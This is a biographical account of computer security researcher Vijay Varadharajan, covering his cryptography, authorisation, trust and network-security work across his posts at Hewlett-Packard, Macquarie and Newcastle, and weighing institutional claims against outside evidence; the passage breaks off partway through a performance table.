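# Vijay Varadharajan: a career in computer security research

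## Education, British Telecom and Hewlett-Packard, 1981–1995

Vijay Varadharajan is a computer security researcher who worked mainly in British industry until 1995 and in Australian universities after that. He was research manager at British Telecom's laboratories in 1987–88 and headed security research at Hewlett-Packard Labs in Bristol from 1988 to 1995. He then moved to Sydney, where he was Dean of computing at the University of Western Sydney (1996–2000) and Microsoft Chair at Macquarie University (2001–2017). From March 2017 to August 2025 he held the Global Innovation Chair in Cyber Security at the University of Newcastle, Australia, whose page *Professor Vijay Varadharajan* now lists him as an honorary professor. The dates come from a profile at Macquarie University. He or his research centre probably supplied the text of these university pages, so they are probably not independent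 evidence of who did something first or how much a product earned.

His research uses a few basic ideas throughout. Authentication means checking that a person, program or device is who or what it claims to be. Authorisation means deciding what an authenticated person, program or device may do. For example, a bank's computer can confirm that a caller is a junior clerk and still reject the clerk's request to transfer a million pounds. A security policy is the set of written rules a system uses to make these decisions. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching secret key can read it.

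### Degrees and first posts

Varadharajan took a first-class degree in electronic engineering at Sussex in 1981 and a doctorate sponsored by British Telecom Research Labs in 1984. Macquarie credits the doctorate to Plymouth and Exeter Universities. Plymouth's library record for the thesis, *Some Cryptographic Techniques For Secure Data Communication* (1984), lists the University of Plymouth as the awarding body, but Plymouth was still a polytechnic in 1984. The Council for National Academic Awards, which granted degrees on behalf of polytechnics, awarded the doctorate. Macquarie probably mentions Exeter because the mathematician R. W. K. Odoni, who wrote several papers with Varadharajan, worked there. The University of Newcastle's *Professor Vijay Varadharajan Technical Distinctions*, a longer account of the research, gives a different thesis title, "Techniques for Securing Computer Communications".

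In 1985 and 1986 he was a research fellow and then a lecturer in computer science, at Plymouth and Reading. Macquarie lists the title and dates of the British Telecom post that followed but does not describe the work. His thesis is the only research that British Telecom is known to have paid for.

### Encrypted pages on Prestel

Prestel was British Telecom's early data service. A subscriber dialled a central computer and called up numbered screens of text, known as frames. Anyone who tapped the telephone line could read them, and so could the people who ran the computer.

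Varadharajan designed and built a microprocessor unit that encrypted data with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the cipher the United States government adopted in the 1970s. Users could store completely or partly encrypted frames on British Telecom's Prestel computer and decrypt them on retrieval, so the encrypted text was unreadable while it was stored there.

DES encrypts eight characters at a time. If the unit encrypted each block separately, every block of eight blanks would produce the same ciphertext, which would reveal the layout of a page with a lot of blank space. Chaining prevents this by mixing each block with the encrypted form of the block before it, but it also means that an error on a noisy telephone line can corrupt more than one block. The thesis compares several chaining techniques for speed, security, error behaviour and the handling of repetitive data, and includes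 statistical tests of how random the output looks.

Both ends of a DES link need the same key and a safe way to get it. Diffie–Hellman key exchange, published in 1976, provides one. Each party raises a public number to a secret power, sends the result to the other, and raises the number it receives to its own secret power. Both end up with the same value, while an eavesdropper would have to work backwards from a power to its exponent, which is very hard for large numbers. In *Practical secure electronic mail system with public key distribution*, Varadharajan and Sanders combine a public-key method for distributing the key with a faster conventional cipher for protecting the message. A sequence of exchanges lets the users authenticate each other.

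The University of Newcastle calls the Prestel work the first secure system of its kind to combine communication with file storage, and reports that the Royal Bank of Scotland used it to store encrypted customer statements. The thesis record confirms the encryption unit and the encrypted frames, but no known independent source confirms the bank's use. The date behind the claim to be first is also uncertain, because Newcastle says the system ran in 1982 on an Apple IIe, which Apple began selling in 1983.

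### RSA beyond the integers

The mathematical part of the doctoral work began from RSA, the public-key system that Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published in 1978. In a toy example, the recipient multiplies the primes 3 and 11 and publishes the product, n = 33, with an exponent, e = 3. The sender encrypts the message 4 by raising it to the power 3 and keeping the remainder on division by 33. Since 4³ = 64 = 33 + 31, the ciphertext is 31. The recipient decrypts it by raising it to the secret exponent, d = 7, and again keeping the remainder. Modulo 33, 31 is equivalent to −2, and (−2)⁷ = −128 = 4 − 4 × 33, so the recipient recovers the message 4.

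The exponents cancel because 3 × 7 = 21, which is one more than (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, and any number that shares no prime factor with 33 gives 1 modulo 33 when raised to the 20th power. Anyone who can factor n can calculate the 20 and use it to find d. Factoring n is the hard step at the sizes used in practice.

Paillier, in *Composite-Residuosity Based Cryptography*, describes RSA and its relatives as systems based on taking roots in a group (a set whose elements can be multiplied and divided) of secret size. Taking roots is easy for someone who knows the size and, as far as anyone can tell, hard for everyone else. The elements don't have to be ordinary numbers, and Varadharajan and Odoni (1985) used square matrices in *Extension of rsa cryptosystems to matrix rings*.

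Suppose the message is now a 2×2 matrix with entries modulo 33. Encryption still raises the message to a power e, but the choice of e changes. Decryption works for every message only if e has no factor in common with the size of the group, and the matrix group is much bigger. Modulo 3, the first row of an invertible matrix can be anything except two zeros, which leaves 8 choices. The second row can be anything except a multiple of the first, which leaves 6. That makes 48 invertible matrices modulo 3, and 3 divides 48, so e = 3 fails.

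An example shows the failure. Cubing the matrix with rows (1, 11) and (0, 1) gives the matrix with rows (1, 33) and (0, 1), which is the identity matrix because 33 counts as zero. The identity cubed is also the identity, so these two different messages have the same ciphertext and no secret exponent can recover both.

Choosing e = 7 avoids this problem. There are 48 invertible 2×2 matrices modulo 3 and 120 × 110 = 13,200 modulo 11, and 7 divides neither number. Every invertible matrix modulo 33 gives the identity when raised to the power 1,320, so 943 works as a secret exponent, because 7 × 943 = 6,601 = 5 × 1,320 + 1. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) encrypts to the matrix with rows (1, 7) and (0, 1). Raising that to the power 943 turns the 7 into 6,601, which leaves remainder 1 on division by 33, so the result is the original matrix. In general, ordinary RSA needs an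 exponent that shares no factor with p − 1 for each prime p in the modulus. For 2×2 matrices, the exponent must also share no factor with p + 1 or with p.

Messages must also be invertible matrices, because a matrix that isn't can become zero when squared, as the one with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) does. Varadharajan and Odoni thought upper triangular matrices, which have zeros below the diagonal, were more practical than arbitrary invertible ones. A sender can check that a triangular matrix is invertible from its diagonal entries alone.

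They showed that computing the exponent of the group (1,320 in the example) requires factoring the modulus, and concluded that the scheme is as secure as RSA. The argument has the same gap as the one for RSA, because an attacker might conceivably read a message without finding the exponent.

Odoni and Varadharajan had also adapted Diffie–Hellman key exchange to matrices. Odoni, Varadharajan and Sanders (1984), in *Public key distribution in matrix rings*, pointed out that for a given prime the matrix version has many more possible secret keys than the original. Extra keys help only if the attacker's computation also becomes harder. Varadharajan and Odoni (1986), in *Security of public key distribution in matrix rings*, traced the system's strength to the difficulty of taking logarithms in cyclic groups, the same kind of problem that protects the original.

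Matrices were one case of a wider theory that also covered polynomials and algebraic number fields (extensions of the ordinary fractions by numbers such as √2). Varadharajan presented work on this theory in *Trapdoor Rings and Their Use in Cryptography* (1985) at the main American cryptography conference. At the time he favoured the matrix version for practical use because it could be applied to images.

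Newcastle calls this framework the most complete work in its area to this day, a stronger claim than outside evidence supports. *RSA-type Algebra Structures*, a later survey and extension of such schemes, credits Varadharajan and Odoni with extending RSA to matrices in 1985. When a matrix scheme by the Irish student Sarah Flannery made the news in 1999, Wayner reminded a cryptography mailing list of the 1985 paper in *Irish scheme for RSA via matrices and the past* (1999), but could not establish that the two schemes were the same. *The Rabin cryptosystem over number fields* (2025) attributes a very general form of RSA to two other mathematicians, Petukhova and Tronin. They had left open how to find suitable number systems, how to compute in them and when the result is secure, and people were still working on these basic practical questions forty years after the thesis.

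### Information flow and secure composition

At Hewlett-Packard Labs, Varadharajan's work moved from ciphers to whole systems. Newcastle credits his team with a complete security design for local and metropolitan networks, a demonstration link between Bristol and Palo Alto, California, and contributions to the network security standard IEEE 802.10. His theoretical work from the same years is easier to trace through publications.

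In *Petri Net Based Modelling of Information Flow Security Requirements*, Varadharajan (1990) examined how to state precisely that secrets do not leak. A Petri net is a diagram of a system in which places hold tokens, and transitions move the tokens when the required places hold them. It suits systems where many things happen at once on different machines. Varadharajan extended the notation so that a designer could express a range of security policies by defining the model's components differently, and gave two examples.

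The larger hope was secure composition, which means building small parts, verifying each one, and joining them into a whole that is known to be secure. But secure parts can form an insecure whole. For example, one program might publish secret data after scrambling it with random numbers, while another publishes random numbers. Neither reveals the secret on its own, but if both are connected to the same random number generator, anyone can unscramble the data.

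Refinement, which means replacing a rough design with a detailed one, has a similar problem. If a design allows a program to output either 0 or 1 whatever the secret bit is, a program that always outputs the secret bit satisfies the design but leaks the secret. A rule like "the door never opens without a badge" can be tested on one run of the system at a time. But leakage depends on what other runs were possible, so removing some of them can create a leak.

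According to Newcastle, Varadharajan was the first to show that, for one information-flow property and a usefully large class of Petri nets, both composition and refinement preserve security. The claim should not be broadened, because Daryl McCullough had already addressed composition in *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987), three years before the Petri-net paper. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) then described restrictiveness, a property that limits what a user can infer about sensitive data and is preserved when secure systems are hooked together. Newcastle also says that Varadharajan recognised that large systems would be too complex for the Petri-net approach in practice, and that a general method was still missing more than twenty years later.

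In 1988 and 1989, according to Newcastle's account, he also applied model checking to security protocols for distributing keys and authenticating users. In model checking, a computer works through every state that a system can reach and tests whether a stated property holds. The properties are written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. Linear temporal logic describes single runs of a system ("whenever the bank accepts a key, the key server has issued it"), and branching temporal logic describes the choices open at each point. The protocols often have only a handful of messages, but an attacker can replay or interleave them in ways that people miss when they check by hand.

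Newcastle traces later work at the US Naval Research Laboratory, Stanford and ETH Zurich back to these early efforts and dates the revival to around 2006. That date is about ten years too late, since Gavin Lowe used a model checker to break a well-known authentication protocol in the mid-1990s. Without the 1988–89 papers, Newcastle's account is the only evidence that the early efforts influenced the later work.

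### Delegation

Delegation means letting a program act with a user's rights, with proof that the user allowed it. Suppose a user wants to print a report stored on a file server. The print server has to fetch the file, but the file server lets only the user read it. Giving the print server the user's password would work, but it would also expose everything else in the user's account. Giving the print server access to all files would make it a prime target for attackers.

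The solution is a token, signed by the user's machine, stating that the print server may read the file until a set time, such as five o'clock. The print server presents the token and authenticates itself. The file server then checks the signature and confirms that the token names that print server, covers the requested file and has not expired. A thief who copies the token cannot use it without also impersonating the print server.

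In *An analysis of the proxy problem in distributed systems*, Varadharajan, Allen and Black (1991) developed two signature-based schemes for delegation, which differ in how much the programs involved must trust one another. They built a public-key and a secret-key version of each scheme and examined what extra trust each version requires. A secret-key version typically needs a central server that shares a key with every participant and that all of them must rely on. They also proposed several ways to revoke a delegation, compared their solutions with a rival architecture by Gasser and McDermott, and designed extensions that would add delegation to Kerberos, a widely used authentication system.

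This is the most cited of the early papers with available figures. Macquarie's publication pages list 79 citations for it and 7 for the RSA paper with Odoni. Newcastle also says that Hewlett-Packard and the Open Software Foundation, an industry consortium, adopted the delegation protocols for the Distributed Computing Environment (DCE), the consortium's toolkit for programs that run across several machines. No independent record of that adoption is known.

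### A language for policies, and Praesidium

DCE already had a form of authorisation. Hewlett-Packard wrote in its journal in 1995 that the security service authenticated a user and then checked what the user was allowed to do. One mechanism was the access control list, which set out the permissions of named users and groups. Such a list can record that traders may place trades, but it has no natural way to record that junior traders may place them only below a certain sum.

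In *Support for joint action based security policies*, Varadharajan and Phillip Allen argued that commercial policies are often richer than military ones and need to support delegation and joint actions, which require several parties to agree. They illustrated this with a worked example from medicine. The general solution at Hewlett-Packard was a language in which administrators could write policies, with a separate server to apply them. Newcastle dates the start of this work to 1990 and names Varadharajan and Allen as pioneers of an approach that later became standard.

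Varadharajan published the design with Crall and Pato in *Issues in the design of secure authorization service for distributed applications* (1998), after he had left the company. They started from the difficulty of managing policies when a company's computing is spread over many machines, and set out the architecture of the Authorization Server, some constructs of its language and the steps for building a working system. Similarly, Woo and Lam (1998), in *Designing a distributed authorization service*, put a policy language on top of existing authentication. Work on policy languages also continued in Bristol, where Lin (1999), in *Integrating Policy-Driven Role Based Access Control with the Common Data Security Architecture*, used one to add role-based rules to a shared framework for security software.

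The product was the HP Praesidium Authorization Server. American Banker's *HP Software Decides Who Should Have Access to Data* describes software that sat on a web server, inspected the contents of web forms and applied a company's rules to them, such as limiting junior traders to deals under $100,000. Administrators could change a rule quickly without rewriting the applications. In HP Professional's *A Conversation with Roberto Medrano* (1998), HP managers gave the example of a business partner who gets access to only one or two screens of a system and a limited set of transactions. The server also kept audit records and could raise an alarm when someone repeatedly tried a forbidden transaction.

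Trade reports disagree on when the product launched. HP Professional gives July 1998, but Tech Monitor reported the first shipments, at $30,000 to $50,000 per server, in an article apparently from 1996. The 1998 date is therefore probably for a web version. Either way, the product reached customers after Varadharajan had left.

Its reception was good but not spectacular. NationsBank ran a pilot, and a Forrester analyst told American Banker that the software was "interesting, (but) not revolutionary". Newcastle records a "Most Innovative Security Product" award from SC Magazine in London in 2000. ESJ's *Authorization Server Secures Security Magazine's Reader's Trust* (1999) reports that SC Magazine's readers voted it Best Internet Security Product, and that the magazine presented the award in London in April 1999. These may well be the same award.

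### The sales claims

The university pages give three different figures for what his work earned.

| Source | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Macquarie University | Six technologies from his time leading security research at HP Labs | Over $4 billion |
| University of Newcastle, technical page | Praesidium Authorization Server alone | Over $1 billion a year for five years |
| University of Newcastle, staff profile | Security technologies to which he contributed | Hundreds of millions of dollars |

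The technical page's figure of more than $5 billion from one product fits oddly with "over 4" from six. No known sales figure for Praesidium from Hewlett-Packard or the trade press could settle it, but market estimates give an idea of what was possible. ClickZ's *Internet Security Market Has Sunny Future* reports that the research firm IDC put the world market for authentication, authorisation and administration software at $1.6 billion in 1998. eWeek's *eFiles* (2001) gives IDC's figure for 2000 as $2.8 billion. Sales of a billion dollars in 1998 would have been over 60 percent of the category and would have made Hewlett-Packard by far the largest seller of internet security software. Network Associates led that $3.2 billion market with 17.1 percent, or about $550 million, and IDC's top three did not include Hewlett-Packard.

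King (2001), in *Hewlett-Packard Unveils Web Service Software*, put Hewlett-Packard's total software sales at about $2 billion a year, so a billion dollars from Praesidium would have been half of the total. At the list price, reaching a billion dollars would also have meant selling 20,000 to 33,000 servers every year.

A billion a year from licences for this one product is therefore not credible. The figure may include computers and services sold with it. It may also cover the whole Praesidium brand, under which Hewlett-Packard sold VirtualVault, a secure web server based on software from SecureWare, a firm it had bought. The staff profile's "hundreds of millions" is at least possible given the size of the market.

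## Dean at Western Sydney and Microsoft Chair at Macquarie, 1996–2017

Little is known about what Varadharajan did as Dean of the School of Computing and IT at the University of Western Sydney, the post he took after leaving Hewlett-Packard. Uday Tupakula, his long-time collaborator, took a master's degree at Western Sydney and then, according to the University of New England's *Dr Uday Tupakula*, a doctorate at Macquarie under Varadharajan. Tupakula later became deputy director of Varadharajan's research centre.

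Varadharajan also worked for a time with Roger Needham, a pioneer of computer security, at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, England. The University of Newcastle gives no date for the visit, but Needham set up the laboratory in 1997 and died in 2003, so Varadharajan probably went there around the time he moved to Macquarie.

### The Microsoft Chair

APNIC's *Vijay Varadharajan* gives his full title at Macquarie as Microsoft Chair Professor in Innovation in Computing. Macquarie University ranks the post with the Federation Fellowships, which the Australian Research Council (ARC) awarded to leading researchers. The name suggests that Microsoft paid for at least part of the chair, and Macquarie lists the company among the supporters of his research. Neither Microsoft nor Macquarie is known to have announced how much the company paid or for how long.

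According to his research centre's yearly bulletin, the University of Newcastle's *ACSRC Research Highlights 2005*, his group ran Microsoft-sponsored security projects for Macquarie postgraduates that year, on topics such as secure routing. That summer he spoke to researchers, developers and consultants at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond about web security and its use in healthcare. He also gave a keynote at a Microsoft Research Asia workshop, and the University of Newcastle's *ACSRC Research Highlights 2006* records another talk at its Beijing laboratory the following year. Independent evidence of his connection with Microsoft comes from a company announcement of February 2003, which Educause (2003) circulated on its security mailing list. The announcement names him as a member of Microsoft's academic advisory board on trustworthy computing.

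The University of Newcastle's *Cybersecurity and defending the digital frontier* calls the chair the first of its kind in the world and credits him with influencing Microsoft's security strategy and policies. Companies had sponsored named professorships long before 2001, so the first claim depends on the meaning of "kind", which the profile does not define. The profile also names no policy or product that changed, so the claim about his influence is hard to assess.

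Between 2002 and 2008 Varadharajan's group extended the ideas behind Praesidium, Hewlett-Packard's authorisation server, to web services, which are programs that call one another over the web. They built an authorisation layer that could handle several types of policy, connected it to Microsoft's .NET software and demonstrated it on patient records held in different places. The University of Newcastle says that this work won a Microsoft Trustworthy Computing Award and that some of the group's policy extensions went into XACML, a standard language for access rules.

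### Hard and soft trust

An authorisation system needs evidence that the information it receives about the program or device making a request is true. One kind of evidence is a certificate, a signed statement from an authority that a particular public key belongs to a particular person or device. Trusted computing adds evidence about software, using a protected chip called a Trusted Platform Module. Varadharajan sat on the advisory board of the industry alliance that first specified the chip.

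As a machine starts, each program computes a short fingerprint of the next one and sends it to the chip before running that program. The chip combines the new fingerprint with the value it already holds and stores a fingerprint of the result. The final value therefore depends on every program that started and the order in which they started, and software cannot reset it without restarting the machine. To check what is running, an outside service sends the chip a random number. The chip signs that number together with the stored value, so an attacker cannot reuse an old answer.

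Certificates and chip measurements are "hard" trust. A device can have a genuine certificate and approved software and still behave badly. An attacker may exploit a flaw in the software after it starts, which leaves the fingerprint unchanged, or the owner may be dishonest. "Soft" trust is evidence from reputation and past behaviour. Varadharajan calls security decisions that use both "trust enhanced security". The University of Newcastle says that he coined the phrase and dates his work on it from 2005. The bibliography *Vijay Varadharajan* lists a 2005 paper with the phrase in its title, on programs that trade on a user's behalf, and a 2006 paper that calls it "a new philosophy".

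In an invented example, a city collects air-quality readings from sensors owned by many firms. One sensor presents a valid certificate, and its chip shows that it runs approved software. But only four of its last ten readings were close to those of neighbouring sensors, so its reputation is 4/10, or 0.4. The city's service requires at least 0.6, so it refuses the data. A service that checked only certificates and software would have accepted it.

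Five good readings in a row would raise the sensor's score to 9/15, or exactly 0.6. But it can recover this way only if the service keeps checking readings it refuses to use, or accepts reports from other services, which may be false. New sensors are another problem because they have no history. If they start with a low score, none can join, and if they start with a high one, the owner of a bad sensor can bring it back under a new name. Hard trust helps prevent this because each new name would need a new certificate. Neither type of evidence determines where the threshold should be. An accurate sensor on an unusually polluted street would also give different readings from its neighbours.

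Varadharajan's group applied the approach to mobile agents, programs that move between computers while doing a job. An agent looking for a cheap flight might run on an airline's machine, where the airline could alter it or read the prices it had collected elsewhere. A certificate can establish which airline owns the machine, but not whether the airline treated earlier agents fairly. The work on agents grew out of the visit to Cambridge and led to two prototypes, a flight finder and an electronic auction.

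The group also applied its trust model to mobile ad hoc networks, in which devices such as military radios pass on one another's messages without a fixed base station. A radio with a valid key can quietly drop messages it should forward. There may also be no permanent authority to issue and withdraw keys, so the group used the model to decide when and how the devices should change them. The Australian Department of Defence supported this research for several years, and Newcastle reports that the group built a fully working system.

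The group later applied the idea to cloud computing, where many customers' programs share the same machines. The University of Newcastle's *ACSRC Research Highlights 2016* describes a design in which signs of an attack lower the trust placed in a program, and lower trust tightens the rules on what it may access.

### Role-based encryption

All these systems rely on a trustworthy machine to guard the data and apply the rules. A hospital that stores patient records on a rented cloud server cannot be sure it has one, because the company that runs the server could read the records. The hospital could encrypt every record separately for each doctor, but then it would have to do more work on every record whenever it added a doctor.

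Most large organisations already avoid this problem in their ordinary access rules by using roles. One table lists the roles each user holds, and another lists what each role may do, so adding a new doctor takes only one new entry in the first table. *Achieving secure role-based access control on encrypted data in cloud storage* (Zhou, Varadharajan and Hitchens, 2013) combined this arrangement with encryption, so that only people who hold the role "doctor" or a more senior one can read a record encrypted to that role. Varadharajan's group had been publishing on role-based encryption since 2011, and other cryptographers published schemes under the same name at about the same time. Much of the Macquarie work was Lan Zhou's doctoral research, for which Zhou (2014) names Varadharajan as principal supervisor and Michael Hitchens as additional supervisor.

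The scheme involves four parties. An administrator holds a master secret and gives each user one personal key. A manager for each role decides who belongs to it and publishes information that reflects the current membership. The person encrypting a record needs only public information. The cloud provider stores the encrypted records but has no key to decrypt them.

A toy example, far simpler than the published schemes, shows how one key per user can be enough. Every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 17. Dr Ahmed's personal key is 3 and Dr Brown's is 5. The doctor role has a public key and a matching secret key, 9. The role's manager publishes the formula x² + 9x + 7, which is (x − 3)(x − 5) + 9 multiplied out. Ahmed puts in 3 and gets 43, which leaves remainder 9. Brown puts in 5 and gets 77, which also leaves 9. An outsider who tries 4 gets 59, which leaves 8, which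 is not the secret key and cannot decrypt anything.

When Dr Chen joins with the personal key 6, the manager publishes a new formula, (x − 3)(x − 5)(x − 6) + 9, again multiplied out. Chen can now recover the 9 and read every record already encrypted to the role. Ahmed and Brown keep their old keys, and nobody has to change the records.

Removing someone is harder. If Brown leaves, the manager picks a new secret key for the role, say 2, and publishes (x − 3)(x − 6) + 2, which multiplies out to x² + 8x + 3. Ahmed and Chen both get 2, but Brown's 5 gives 68, which leaves 0, so Brown cannot read records encrypted under the new key. Brown may still remember the old key, 9, so the hospital must also re-encrypt the old records or make sure Brown can never obtain copies of them. No scheme can revoke access to records that Brown has already decrypted and saved.

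The toy version is also too insecure for real use. Ahmed knows the 9, so he can subtract it from the published formula, factor what remains and find his colleagues' personal keys. The published schemes need more complex mathematics to prevent this kind of attack.

Even with a secure scheme, the provider can see how large the records are and when people fetch them, and the names of roles can be revealing. A file encrypted to "oncologist" suggests that the patient has cancer, even if the provider can't read it. Zhou and colleagues therefore store the encrypted records in a public cloud and keep sensitive information about the organisation's structure in a private cloud that the organisation controls. Encryption also doesn't stop a provider from deleting a record.

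The group built a prototype on Amazon's cloud services. In the 2013 paper, Zhou and colleagues reported that each user needed only one decryption key and that the system's operations were efficient however complicated the roles and membership became. A later paper, *Cryptographic Role-Based Access Control, Reconsidered*, proves two lower bounds on the work needed to change policies in systems of this type and concludes that frequent changes inherently require a lot of work. The two findings are compatible if publishing new information about a role takes little work but protecting its old records takes a lot. Hospitals would face this extra work because their staff change all the time.

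Decryption can also be slow on a phone or other weak device. Sultan, Varadharajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Role-Based Encryption Scheme for Securing Outsourced Cloud Data*, let the user hand the most demanding part of the calculation to the cloud. In such schemes, the user gives the cloud a disguised key. The cloud does most of the calculation without access to the decrypted data, and the user does the small part that remains. Sultan and colleagues also extended role-based encryption to several independent organisations, so that, for example, a doctor at one hospital could read a record that another hospital had stored.

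Most of the remaining difficulties concern people. The early schemes depended on a single trusted administrator for all users and roles. In *Secure administration of cryptographic role-based access control for large-scale cloud storage systems*, Zhou, Varadharajan and Hitchens considered this unrealistic for large systems. An administrator who can issue any key can also issue one to an accomplice. Encryption also cannot detect a manager who gives the doctor role to the wrong person. Their 2015 paper, *Trust Enhanced Cryptographic Role-Based Access Control for Secure Cloud Data Storage*, addressed this with trust models, which brought the soft evidence of the earlier research into the encrypted system. Zhou's thesis has one model for data owners and another for data users.

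Patient records were the group's main test case. In *A Secure Role-Based Cloud Storage System For Encrypted Patient-Centric Health Records*, Zhou, Varadharajan and Gopinath (2016) designed a system that gave doctors, nurses and other staff different access rights. They argued that it could fix security weaknesses in the Australian government's national electronic health record, then called the Personally Controlled Electronic Health Record. Nothing suggests that the government adopted it, and the centre's own bulletin that year mentioned only the system's "potential" in commercial healthcare.

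Newcastle reports that the research received the 2011 Wilkes Award, a prize for papers in the British Computer Society's *Computer Journal*.

### Floods of traffic and very small devices

Varadharajan and Tupakula worked on distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a website or network with traffic until legitimate users cannot get through. The victim often cannot tell where the traffic comes from, because the attacking machines put false return addresses on their messages. Blocking the traffic once it reaches the victim may also be too late, because it may already have filled the victim's connection.

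They proposed involving the victim's internet provider. During an attack, each router at the edge of the provider's network marks traffic heading for the victim with its own identifying number. The mark shows where a message entered the network even if its return address is false. A central controller can then instruct the routers where the attack enters to drop messages that match it, while other customers' traffic passes as usual. The method works only on the networks of providers that install it.

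The group implemented its techniques in 2003 and 2004. The University of Newcastle says they were the most efficient known at the time, but no known independent comparison supports this. The Defence Department, and then a national security research programme in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, funded further development, which extended the work to wireless and mobile phone networks.

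TrustLite, which Varadharajan and three co-authors presented at the EuroSys conference in 2014, protects devices too small and cheap for the security hardware of a PC. A smart electricity meter, for example, might run all its programs in one shared memory, so a bug in the display software could expose the secret key that signs the meter's readings. TrustLite adds hardware that allows or blocks each memory access depending on which program makes it, so only the signing program can read the key.

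A small loader sets these rules when the device starts and then locks them. If the processor interrupts the signing program halfway through, part of the key may be in the processor's temporary storage, so the hardware saves and clears that storage before any other program runs. These measures keep programs apart even if the device's operating system is faulty, but they cannot repair a bug in the signing program.

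Varadharajan's group also studied weaknesses in anti-virus software and proposed defences against them.

### The Optus Macquarie University Cyber Security Hub

For most of this period Macquarie taught little security to undergraduates. The University of Newcastle's *ACSRC Research Highlights 2012* records that a Macquarie team came fourth of 21 in a national student cyber defence contest that year, although Macquarie had no undergraduate security course. Varadharajan organised Macquarie's part in the contest.

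In 2015 he proposed a cyber security institute at Macquarie. According to the University of Newcastle's *ACSRC Research Highlights 2015*, he conceived the idea with Natalie Klein, a professor in the law school, then worked with the business and arts faculties on a plan for a hub across several faculties. The plan went to Macquarie's executive in November.

Optus, one of Australia's largest telephone companies, put $5 million into the cyber security hub over seven years, and Macquarie University matched it, according to the university's *Partnering in success*. Computerworld's *Optus and CBA head back to uni* (2016) wrongly attributed the whole $10 million to Optus. Macquarie's *$10 million partnership with Optus for new cyber security hub* (2016) announced the agreement on 30 May 2016, and the hub opened on 1 August. It offered research, consultancy and short courses, and had trained more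 than 250 Optus employees by May 2017. Undergraduates could now take an information technology degree with a major in cyber security.

Varadharajan's Macquarie profile calls him the hub's founder. The university's press releases about the agreement do not mention him or Klein, and quote David Wilkinson, a deputy vice-chancellor, and John Paitaridis, the head of Optus Business. Macquarie and Optus already had a formal relationship, dating from 2014, when Macquarie staff gave cyber security seminars to employees of Singtel, Optus's parent company. The money may well have come through that relationship.

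Varadharajan held neither of the hub's known leadership posts. Johnson lists himself in *Michael Johnson* as its founding scientific director in 2016–17, and Science in Public's *Professor Dali Kaafar to lead research* names Christophe Doche as executive director and Kaafar as Johnson's successor from October 2017. The evidence fits a narrower description of Varadharajan as co-originator, with Klein, of the academic plan that preceded the hub. That description rests on his own centre's account, though it predates the Optus agreement and gives Klein some of the credit. Varadharajan left for Newcastle in March 2017, seven months after the hub opened.

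## The cyber security chair at Newcastle, 2017–2025

Varadharajan's new post was the Global Innovation Chair in Cyber Security. Macquarie University ranks it with the ARC's Laureate Fellowships, which succeeded the Federation Fellowships, so his old and new posts had about the same standing. In March 2022 he also became chief cyber strategist, but no known source explains what that role involved. He was also an affiliate of the Hunter Medical Research Institute, and hospitals appear often in his research from these years.

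### The research centre

The Advanced Cyber Security Engineering Research Centre (ACSRC), which he had created at Macquarie, moved with him. Its founding date is uncertain, but its yearly bulletins go back to at least 2005. Tupakula also worked at Newcastle until he left for the University of New England in June 2023. Kallol Karmakar, a doctoral student on a scholarship from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, finished his thesis on software-defined networks in 2019 and became Varadharajan's most regular co-author.

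The centre opened three laboratories in September 2019, according to the University of Newcastle. Two of them, for system security and for "smart" networks, share servers, network switches, drones, connected devices and healthcare equipment. The third, for malware, is cut off from the rest of the university's network. Each student gets a set of virtual machines (simulated computers) for running experiments, sitting exams or attacking other students' systems in competitions. An engineer from the software company VMware, a partner in the set-up, called it the first of its kind in an Australian university.

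The university also launched a Master of Cyber Security, probably in May 2019, since the centre's news places the launch shortly before the laboratories opened. Hunter Water, the regional water company, which was blocking about a million suspicious emails a day, worked with Varadharajan's centre on connected devices and on sharing data between organisations. APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, worked with Newcastle on using software-defined networks to protect connected devices.

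Macquarie's profile of Varadharajan lists 21 ARC grants over 27 years and seven grants from Australian defence agencies, but these totals cover most of his career. The grants known from the later Newcastle years were mostly shares in larger projects or small contracts. In 2023 he was on two teams that won ARC money for shared research facilities. One team, with the Australian National University and the University of Sydney, was funded for research on electricity grid security. The other, led by Longbing Cao of the University of Technology Sydney, was funded for a virtual-reality system. He and Karmakar also won a government grant to work with the Tamburlaine winery on secure automated service for its wholesale customers.

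### Checking each connection

In a traditional network, the manufacturer's built-in software determines where each switch sends traffic. In a software-defined network (SDN), a central program called the controller gives the switches their forwarding rules. This lets an administrator change the whole network from one place, but an attacker who takes over the controller can do the same. Standardisation adds another risk because it reduces the software differences that often stopped an attack on one company's switches from working on another's.

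In *A Policy based Security Architecture for Software Defined Networks* (2018), Varadharajan, Karmakar and colleagues added a program to the controller to check each new connection against a written security policy. The approach resembles the authorisation server from Varadharajan's Hewlett-Packard years, but applies to routes through a network rather than business transactions. Each rule has 13 fields, including the user, the device, the two networks at the ends of the connection, the service and the path, followed by an action such as "allow". An asterisk in a field means "anything".

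In one of their tests, an employee called Alice visits another company and tries to open her employer's staff website over its network. Her first packet of data reaches a switch at the edge of her employer's network. The switch has no rule for this traffic, so it queries the controller. The policy program looks for a rule that matches the details of the request. It finds none, and because the system blocks anything that no rule permits, the switch drops the request.

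The administrator then adds a rule that allows Alice, on one particular device, to reach one server for web traffic. The rule has asterisks for her starting location and path. When she tries again, the program checks each field, finds a match and has the controller install forwarding rules in the switches along the route. The rest of her traffic follows those rules without another check. If she borrowed a colleague's laptop, the device field would not match and the controller would reject the route.

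Other rules restrict location or path. In another test, web traffic from one machine had to pass through switches 1, 5 and 4, while file transfers from a second machine had to pass through 1, 3 and 4. A rule can also require every network on the path to have a minimum security label. When a connection crosses several organisations' networks, a token carries such conditions to each controller in turn, and each controller also applies its own policy.

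The labels were a weak point because an administrator set them when installing a controller, based on the manufacturer's reputation, and they did not change if the controller later misbehaved. Varadharajan and colleagues also assumed that the controllers were secure. The rule for Alice identifies her device by its hardware address, which software can fake, so the network needs a separate way to authenticate devices.

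The checks take time. Varadharajan and colleagues measured how many routes a controller could set up in a network of 500 switches. The controller handled all requests at 4,000 a second, with or without the policy program. The results at 5,000 a second were as follows.

| Policy rules stored | Routes set up per second |
|---|---|
| No policy program | 4,980 |
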